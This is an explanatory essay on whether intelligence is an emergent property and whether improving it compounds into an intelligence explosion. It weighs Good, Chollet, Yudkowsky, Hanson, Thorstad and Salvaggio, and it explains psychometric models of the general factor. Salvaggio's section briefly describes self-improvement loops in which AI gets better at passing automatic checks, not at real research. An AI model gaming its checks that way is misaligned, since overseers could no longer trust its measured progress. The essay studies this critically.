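# Is intelligence an emergent property of systems, and does improving it bring increasing returns?

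## What the two claims say and what their terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines improve machine intelligence at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. Much of the argument over whether one could happen concerns two claims. The first is that intelligence is an emergent property, which arises when many parts interact in a brain, a computer program or a community of researchers, so the system contains no single quantity that an engineer could increase to make it more intelligent. The second is that improving intelligence brings increasing returns, because a more intelligent system is better at improving intelligence. People often conflate the two claims and offer the first as a reason to reject the second. Whether it is a reason depends on what "emergent", "intelligence" and "increasing returns" mean, and each term has more than one sense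 in the literature.

### Good's argument for an explosion

The statistician Irving John Good made the classic case in a paper that later authors date to 1965 or 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
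3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step reasons that since the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. This follows only if a designer can raise intelligence, so that more skill in design produces a more intelligent machine. Ashby (1956) had made a similar assumption a decade earlier in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He observed that machines had long given people physical power far beyond that of their own muscles, and he thought recent developments would let machines do the same for the intellect, which treats intelligence as something like horsepower.

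The move from the third step to the fourth also assumes that gains in intelligence don't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every generation improves on its parent, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises even 25% above where it began. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs into a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input that nothing else can replace.

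Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Good's claim is easiest to understand if there is one unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies coherently to machines. Several philosophers have doubted that there is. Thorstad grants the concept for the sake of argument and attacks the growth assumption instead. He also allows that a defender might restate the argument without appealing to general intelligence, in which case objections to the concept would not apply.

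### How people build and measure AI systems

Good did not know what kind of machine would come. Today the systems in question are mostly AI models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A program trains a model by changing its weights in many small steps so that its outputs on example texts or practice problems score better on a chosen measure. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform to train a model, try out a research idea or run the finished product. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

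Engineers choose the training procedure and the data but do not program the resulting abilities one by one, which is a large part of why the word "emergent" is so common in this field.

A developer can get a more capable model by using more compute or by finding better methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure the methods by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling efficiency halves the compute needed. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to find better methods, which produce better AI systems, which then help to find further improvements. This loop does not necessarily speed up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies probably contribute to their own improvement in some way, and that AI has done so for a long time.

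### Emergence, weak and strong

Each molecule in a gas has a position and a speed, but only the gas as a whole has a temperature, which reflects the average energy of the molecules' random motion. *Emergent Properties*, a web page by a self-declared reductionist, gives temperature as an example of emergence in its weakest and most obvious sense, in which a property arises from the interaction of lower-level things that don't have it themselves. The page adds that this kind of emergence shouldn't worry reductionists.

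Emergence becomes interesting when the whole is hard to predict from the parts. The best-known scientific statement of this idea is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), in which the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and rebuild the world. His most telling example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed. He argued that new properties appear at each level of size and complexity, and that finding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

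This thesis is about prediction, and people may still be able to understand and use an emergent property once they have found it. In Anderson's own example, understanding superconductivity led to the discovery of the Josephson effect, which made far more accurate electrical measurement possible.

Anderson assumed that the laws governing the parts determine what the whole does. Philosophers call emergence "strong" where that fails. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The idea goes back at least to British Emergentism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, reached its most developed form in the work of C. D. Broad. In 1925 Broad described wholes whose properties nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of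 the parts taken separately or in other combinations. In weak emergence, the deduction is possible in principle, however laborious. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes the two by their consequences, since only weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical.

The claim that intelligence is emergent is best read as a claim of weak emergence. Chalmers thinks consciousness is strongly emergent, but he finds no other clear case. He lists the "cognitive" behaviour of artificial neural networks and the intelligence that evolution produced among examples where the high-level facts follow from the low-level ones, though deducing them may be very difficult. Someone who held that intelligence is strongly emergent would have to argue that a model's ability to prove a theorem doesn't follow from its weights and inputs.

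The most exact account of weak emergence requires more than that a property be deducible from the parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at each tick according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Although the rule is simple, Bedau knew of no formula for working out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, would grow forever. The only method was to run the rule and watch. The temperature of a gas would probably not count as weakly emergent, because it can be calculated as a simple average. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls properties that follow so easily from the components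 "resultant".

A trained AI model fits Bedau's definition rather well. Its developer has every weight and can derive the model's answer to any question by running it, but there is usually no shorter way to derive that answer.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from Wilson among others, that Bedau has described only a limit on what people can know, not a feature of the world. Bedau holds that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the simulation step by step. The dispute matters less to a designer than to a metaphysician, because on either view, someone who changes a part of such a system has to run the changed system to learn what the change did. Improving the system therefore takes a lot of work, but it is still possible.

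### What "intelligence" refers to

Good defined his machine by "all the intellectual activities of any man". This definition gives no way to measure a machine that is better at some activities and worse at others. Researchers have since used at least three notions of intelligence that can be measured, if imperfectly.

Intelligence can mean the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Two systems can be compared on this definition by testing how well each achieves set goals across a range of environments, though the result depends on which environments are included and how much weight each one gets. A related definition, which Thorstad takes from the AI researcher François Chollet, is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had.

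Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean the general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the single dimension that accounts for much of that correlation. The counterpart for machines is a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Researchers dispute whether such a factor corresponds to any one thing inside a person or a model.

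Intelligence can also mean the capacity to do research. Good (1962) had this meaning in mind when he imagined machines that would bring major medical advances every month while human scientists played a secondary role. Cunningham and colleagues define a modern threshold for this capacity, called R&D automatability, which AI reaches when it can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those human researchers make, at equal cost.

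Good's loop depends on the capacity for research, which can vary separately from the other capacities. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems get better at AI research while improving much less at most economically valuable work. A model might also improve on benchmarks but add little to a laboratory's progress because it lacks taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. So the loop could still run even if intelligence in the goal-achieving sense were proved to be many separate abilities, and a clear general factor would not be enough to start it.

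### Senses of "increasing returns"

Economists say that production has increasing returns to scale when output rises by a larger percentage than inputs. A laboratory has increasing returns, for example, if doubling its staff and chips triples its discoveries.

People also speak of increasing returns when past output makes later output easier, as when one discovery supplies the tools for the next. It is at least as familiar for past output to make later output harder. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer.

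The remaining sense is a growth rate that rises while the inputs stay fixed. This is easy to confuse with past output making later output easier. Suppose a laboratory's staff and chips never change, and when its algorithmic efficiency is 100 units, it adds 10 units a month, a growth rate of 10%. If it adds 15 a month once efficiency reaches 200, past progress has made further progress easier, but the growth rate has fallen to 7.5%. If it adds 20, the growth rate stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the laboratory adds more than 20.

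Cunningham and colleagues call this last outcome self-sustaining acceleration. They define its threshold using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Growth accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, counting every path by which efficiency affects that rate.

Only this kind of increasing returns would produce the intelligence explosion Good described. Returns to scale come from hiring more people and buying more chips, so progress that depends on them stops speeding up when the hiring and buying stop. Past discoveries can help later ones, but too little to cause an explosion, as the example of the laboratory adding 15 a month shows. Steady exponential growth is also slower than people often assume. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would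 take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. He contrasts this with a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Infinite capabilities are a feature of the equations, but not every definition of an intelligence explosion requires them. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. A temporary acceleration could meet Muehlhauser's definition. This is a real possibility because an elasticity above 1 today may fall as some input runs short.

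### Four questions that are easy to confuse

This topic involves four separate questions: whether intelligence is emergent, whether anyone can change it locally by adjusting a small part of the system, whether it grows predictably when developers scale up inputs such as compute and data, and whether improvements compound.

Temperature shows that a property can be emergent whether or not increases in it compound. It is emergent, at least in the broad sense. Adjusting one molecule won't raise it appreciably, but a burner under the vessel will, and an engineer can calculate in advance by how much. Whether the rise then compounds depends on what is in the vessel, although temperature is equally emergent in either case. Hot air loses heat faster to its surroundings. In a mixture of fuel and air, heat speeds up the chemical reaction, which releases more heat, and the temperature climbs faster and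 faster until the fuel is gone.

The same separation is possible for AI. If no small set of weights holds a model's intelligence, then a machine cannot make itself more intelligent by tuning such a set, but it could still train a new model with better methods, which act on all the weights at once. Emergence would count against compounding only through some further fact about the resources that improvement takes. Bedau's account suggests one. If the only way to learn what a change does is to run the changed system, then every improvement needs experiments, and a shortage of compute to run them could hold back even a very intelligent designer.

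## The conceptual argument that intelligence belongs to a whole system

Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue from what intelligence is, without appealing to any experiment. No one author gives the whole argument, but the pieces fit together roughly like this:

1. What an agent can achieve depends on its brain or program together with its body, its surroundings, its tools and the culture it learned from.
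2. Agents have many different abilities, and there is no correct way to add them up into one amount of intelligence.
3. So nobody can make an agent more intelligent across the board by turning up one part or setting.
4. So an AI system that works on its own design will not set off an explosion.

Much of the argument's account of intelligence is right, and even some of the people who most fear an intelligence explosion accept it, but the argument's conclusion is harder to justify.

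### Brains, bodies and culture

Chollet made the best-known version of the case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI" for a program that would start the loop of self-improvement.

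Chollet argues that tuning an agent's brain can't raise its intelligence without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt can't raise a factory line's output without limit. The mind, its senses and its environment would have to develop together. He imagines putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that move with the head, and he doubts it would last more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, don't develop human intelligence.

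Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a particular skill, but this doesn't tell us how much. If an AI takes three days to learn to control an octopus body, its dependence on a body has delayed it by three days. As for the children, there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without other people, because other people were always there. Our inability to do it doesn't show that an engineer couldn't design a mind that can. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players, and he thinks no human could reinvent the art alone and then beat the masters. AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself.

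The Go example is weaker than it looks, because Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could learn the result of every practice game immediately. Few scientific questions can be checked so quickly and definitively. But the argument from feral children doesn't fit current systems well either. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, so these models don't lack exposure to culture.

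Chollet also argues that if the brain were what mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replies that humans are all small variations on one design, so we can't infer from their differences how intelligent a different design might be. Einstein's brain, for example, was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky asks of every argument of this kind why it doesn't also prove that humans can't greatly outdo chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their environment too and the cleverest of them don't build rockets.

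This test refutes the unqualified claim that surroundings hold every mind close to the human level, but it doesn't show how much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from our brains. Chollet points out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing, few words and few intellectual challenges, and people then had no rockets. Neither a chimpanzee raised in a city nor a human raised alone in a jungle becomes an engineer, so brain and culture must both be necessary. Improving one then helps until the other becomes the limit. Likewise, on Chollet's factory line, a faster belt is useless if the workers can't keep up, but a manager who notices this can hire more.

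The disagreement is partly about which input is scarce. Chollet says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky, in the MIRI reply, imagines running the minds of AI researchers 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. He thinks that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. He has no data for either number, but for Chollet to be right, the speedup factor from faster researchers would have to be close to 1, which is hard to believe.

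### What counts as the self

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang moved the argument from the single brain to society in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement takes place at the level of human civilization rather than of individuals. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries quotes this observation and agrees with most of the essay. Chollet similarly says that civilization will create superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any one person to build something greater than itself.

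The observation is true of people, since nobody could make a computer from scratch. Applying it to AI assumes that a machine would be in the position of one person, but developers can run many copies of a trained model at once, so the better comparison may be with a whole research community. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether we imagine one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole system pursues its goals coherently. He also argues that a single agent could get much further than civilization has, and cites the chess computer Deep Blue. His other examples include a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human minds combine inefficiently because speech is so slow, though one game of chess is weak evidence for that.

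The economist Robin Hanson thinks a "local" intelligence explosion is implausible. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of one, in which a single AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and use it to improve rapidly. Radio and Podcast's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023) gives one of his reasons, which is that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly, in small steps. This counts against a single team improving much faster than the rest of the world, but the AI industry as a whole could still speed up.

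In November 2026 the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that every self-improvement loop needs a signal that can stand in for human judgement, and something that can change the signal when it stops being useful. In code and mathematics, a program can supply the signal by checking answers automatically. Salvaggio credits training against such checks with much of the models' recent gain in those fields, but he says this doesn't show that they are also getting better at the other things their own improvement would require. He cites an experiment in which AI agents working on unpublished research questions managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

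Salvaggio compares a closed loop of this kind to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The resulting howl compounds, getting louder on each trip round the circuit until the amplifier reaches its limit. The pitch that grows is whichever one the room and equipment happen to favour. The comparison therefore suggests that a closed loop of AI research might amplify the wrong thing, such as skill at passing automatic checks, rather than fail to grow.

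People can correct this by changing the checks. Whether the system is then still improving itself depends on where one draws its boundary. A laboratory made up of models, chips and engineers has the judgement that a model alone may lack, because the engineers supply it. The engineers can stay, but self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up without more of them. That becomes difficult if every new model needs as much of their attention as the last one did.

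### One scale or many

Chollet goes further and says that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method can beat random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that "all possible problems" covers mostly worlds that, unlike ours, have no patterns. In such a world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times is as likely as ever to come up tails.

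He illustrates the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads, so after four heads and no tails the probability is 5/6. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it ignores the order of the flips. If they repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads each time, while a person soon predicts every flip. In a world with patterns, then, the person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed 73% rule.

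That still allows some minds to be more general than others, but it doesn't provide a scale for ranking all of them. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the fullest argument for this view, using "intelligence" in the goal-achieving sense. To express that as one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, weight them, score the system on each and combine the scores. A different list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result.

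They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas, worse than human in others, and capable of both brilliant insights and absurd mistakes within a single field. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad ability. They also argue that if intelligences have no linear order, an intelligence explosion can't be graphed as exponential growth in intelligence, because the vertical axis of such a graph needs a quantity.

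Suppose that system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. If both subjects count equally, A is ahead by 60 to 55. If vision counts double, B is ahead by about 57 to 50. So there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall. But a system C that scores 95 and 70 beats both of them under any weighting. Good's ultraintelligent machine, better than humans at every intellectual activity, would be superior to them in the same way, so the idea doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a machine with uneven abilities is much more likely than one like C. They may be right, but the fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't establish it.

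Yudkowsky's own side of the debate accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity. The online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says so under the heading *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* It grants that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it points out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. The obstacles need not lie just above the human level. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines can't greatly surpass us because intelligence is complicated. It doesn't support an intelligence explosion, though, because a gap of that size could also open through decades of steady progress.

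Robin Hanson argues against a single scale of intelligence by comparing "intelligence" to "betterness." His 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion* imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to better himself and the theory, and before long can make everything better. Nobody worries about this, he argues, because "better" covers countless largely unrelated improvements, and no theory covers them all. He suspects that "intelligence" is a similar word for many good qualities of minds. In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he describes intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general.

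The comparison works only if mental abilities are as unrelated as the things that "better" applies to. "Strength", which came up in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is an intermediate case. It makes sense to talk about how strong someone is because different measures of strength correlate. A person's strength isn't located in any one muscle, but a few months of exercise will improve most of the measures together.

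*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that it may be very hard to build something that performs well across many domains, so that generalists always do badly compared with specialists. That would favour Hanson. The post proposes getting around this by connecting many specialists in a network. This might work, but if each specialist needed its own improvements, the network would be a box of tools like the one Hanson describes, and a discovery about one tool wouldn't do much for the others.

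### Improving a system that has no dial

Chiang doubted that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone clever enough could find. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, cowtrix replies with the "bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton claims that over several decades of AI research, general methods that can exploit more compute have beaten methods that rely on human insight into the problem. If so, compute has been something close to an intelligence knob, located outside the program.

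An emergent property may or may not have a single control. Temperature is emergent, and we can change it by adjusting the burner under the vessel. The efficiency of a market, meaning how cheaply and reliably it gets goods to the people who value them most, is also emergent, but no single control sets it. It depends on how many people trade, what they know, what fees they pay and whether they can enforce contracts. These factors also affect each other. For example, lower fees do little in a market where nobody trusts the sellers.

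Even so, people have made markets more efficient with standard weights, published prices and courts that enforce agreements. A market can therefore be improved without a dial for efficiency, but someone has to find out what is wrong with that particular market. The success of the last reform is a poor guide to how much the next one will achieve.

If intelligence resembles temperature, raising one input alone should improve performance on most tasks by a predictable amount each time. If it resembles the efficiency of a market, gains should come from many separate fixes, each of which helps with some tasks and depends on earlier fixes. Researchers can look for these patterns in test scores, in models of different sizes and in attempts to change a model's internal workings. Both patterns could also occur, with more compute producing the first and better methods the second. That would matter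 a great deal for self-improvement, because an AI system can contribute methods by thinking, but more compute requires somebody to build chips and supply power.

Chollet suggests that belonging to a whole system might directly reduce the returns to improvement, because a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. The number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows faster than the number of parts, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 190 among twenty. Yudkowsky asks again why this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. Their doing so shows that the difficulty of coordination has not been prohibitive so far, but only measurement can show how steeply it rises.

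Some people use "emergence" to argue for an intelligence explosion. They expect large models to acquire new abilities in sudden jumps, a few of which might take AI far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad accepts that emergent abilities are real and that a series of jumps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but he sees no argument yet that makes this at all likely.

### Which abilities have to compound

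Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts explosive growth should say what is going to grow. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years. He asks in what sense that could be true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI. He thinks intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, and cites findings that exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks.

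But a chess rating is a logarithmic measure. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A rating that rises linearly therefore corresponds to odds that grow exponentially, and neither the rating nor the odds is the true measure of chess skill. This makes Thorstad's demand more pressing, since growth can't be called "linear" or "accelerating" until someone has chosen the units, but it also weakens the evidence he takes from ratings.

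One way to meet the demand is to track algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence, since everyone can agree on what it means to use half as much compute. The measured efficiency will differ from one test to another, so the choice of test still matters, but the objection that intelligence has no linear order doesn't apply to a graph of efficiency over time.

The many dimensions of intelligence don't prevent an intelligence explosion if the few that AI research uses can compound. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention image classifiers that might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but a system with that flaw could still find a cheaper way to train its successor.

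Chalmers argued in 2010 that any increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose design abilities were somewhat greater than the average person's and who designed a computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad objects that this conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Chalmers could, as Thorstad allows, make the argument about design ability alone, but the example would then require Turing's machines to have been able to design things, and it isn't obvious that they could. The example is also a single case from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

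In a comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), antigonus pointed out another conflation, between two claims about difficulty. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the difficulty, perhaps measured in time, that a designer of intelligence *x* has in building a mind of intelligence *y*. If *y* stays the same, *f*(*x*, *y*) plausibly falls as *x* rises, because a better designer finds any given job easier. But an explosion requires *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) to fall as *x* rises, so that each designer finds it easier to surpass itself than the previous designer did. An AI with an IQ of 180 might build one with an IQ of 190 much faster than people could, yet still take longer than people took to build the AI with an IQ of 180. The notation treats intelligence as a single number, but the same distinction applies if *x* and *y* stand only for skill at AI research.

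Most of Thorstad's reasons for expecting growth to slow have nothing to do with emergence and would apply equally if intelligence were one simple quantity. He thinks that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary, so it needs strong evidence. He also thinks that good ideas become harder to find, and that physical limits will rule out some ways of improving, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

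The number of abilities does matter to his argument about bottlenecks. AI research involves writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting the results and waiting for chips to run them. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster without limit and the last tenth can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. That would fit ten years of research into one, which would be dramatic but not an explosion. So the variety of abilities that make up intelligence is a real obstacle if the ones research needs improve separately and one of them lags. This might happen if automatic checks make models better at code but not at judgement. If the abilities tend to rise together, it hardly matters how many there are. Psychologists have studied whether they do in people, and why, for more than a century.

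## Evidence from human intelligence: one cause or many interacting parts

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in six subjects and found that every pair of subjects correlated positively. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even English and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.54. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in almost every collection of mental tests. What the pattern implies about improving a mind depends on what causes it.

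### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Suppose that a large group of people take four tests, and their scores have these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

In Spearman's model, each score is a multiple of one general quantity, *g*, plus something specific to that test. The multiple is the test's loading. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations in the table. For vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, divide by the correlation between those two tests, and take the square root, which gives √(0.56 × 0.48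 / 0.42) = 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory.

Four loadings now reproduce all six correlations, which would not be possible for every set of six. Spearman checked for this by splitting the four tests into two pairs in each possible way and multiplying the two pairs' correlations. If one factor accounts for the whole table, the products must be equal, and here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Real data fit less neatly. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with each other more strongly than one factor allows, so psychologists add narrower factors for verbal ability, spatial ability and so on. The square of a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for. That share averages about 44% in this example and typically 40 to 50% in real tests.

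Spearman thought *g* reflected a mental energy flowing through the whole brain. Others have proposed that it reflects processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that there is good evidence that these matter, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) add that a general factor follows mathematically from any table of positive correlations, so using *g* to explain the correlations only restates them. They compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income and education but doesn't cause them. They call *g* emergent in the sense that it results from the correlations rather than causing them.

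Whatever its cause, the *g* factor describes differences between people. Clones raised identically would differ in their scores only by luck, so their scores would yield no *g*, but each clone could still be highly intelligent. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) warn against inferring a general-intelligence module in the brain from a general factor in the scores. The same warning applies to general factors in the benchmark scores of AI models.

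### Tests that draw on the same small parts

Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 on that such a table could arise without any general cause. He imagined the mind as many small elements, which he called bonds, and supposed that each test draws on some of them.

Suppose the strengths of 100 bonds vary independently from person to person, and a test score is the total strength of the bonds that the test uses. Vocabulary uses 64 of them, arithmetic 49, puzzles 36 and memory 25, all picked at random. On average, vocabulary and arithmetic share 0.64 × 0.49 × 100 = 31.36 bonds. Their correlation is this number divided by √(64 × 49) = 56, which gives 0.56. The other pairs work the same way and reproduce the table above exactly. Anyone who does well on all four tests simply has more strong bonds than most people. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit a modern version of this model and calls it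 statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, doubts that Thomson offered a real alternative. If a bond can contribute to any test, it is already a small piece of general ability, and a pool of such bonds is general intelligence divided into parts. Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on earlier steps, so something has to coordinate the bonds. Adding more bonds would do little to raise intelligence if the weakness lay in coordinating them.

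The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes destroys one narrow ability, whereas a theory of widely shared bonds predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) question how robust the evidence for these objections is. They also argue that some overlap between tests is inevitable, because nobody seems able to write a test that measures only one thing.

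### Abilities that help each other grow

The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts with abilities that are unrelated and become correlated as a child develops, because each helps the others to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

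*dxᵢ/dt* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ/Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ*  (summing over every ability *j* other than *i*)

Here *xᵢ* is the child's present level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* determines how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach without help. The first term produces growth that levels off at *Kᵢ*. The second term adds the help from the other abilities, and the weight *Mᵢⱼ* measures how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

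Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every *K* independently, so a person born with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have high limits for the rest. The final scores were almost uncorrelated when all the weights were zero, but when all the weights were 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the scores well. They got almost the same result when they turned off the mutual help and made each person's limits correlate instead, as a real general cause would.

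In the equation, an ability stops growing when *xᵢ* equals *Kᵢ* plus the weighted sum of the other abilities. With 16 abilities and every weight at 0.05, the total is then the sum of the limits divided by (1 − 15 × 0.05), which is four times what it would be without mutual help. At a weight of 0.06, it is ten times as large. At one-fifteenth, or about 0.067, the divisor reaches zero and growth never stops. The paper excludes such large weights because human intelligence doesn't grow without limit. Still, in the model, ability arises from interacting parts and can either level off or grow without limit, depending on how strongly the parts help each other.

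Suppose that, in the simulation with weights of 0.05, we raise the limit on one ability by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary that corresponds to 15 points on an IQ scale. That ability's final score rises by about 0.84 standard deviations, and each of the other 15 rises by about 0.14, or two points. The improvement spreads to the other abilities, but a small experiment might well miss gains that small.

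### A bottleneck that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes, but gives the most importance to executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and protect it from distraction. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory holds that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so it doesn't reintroduce *g* under another name.

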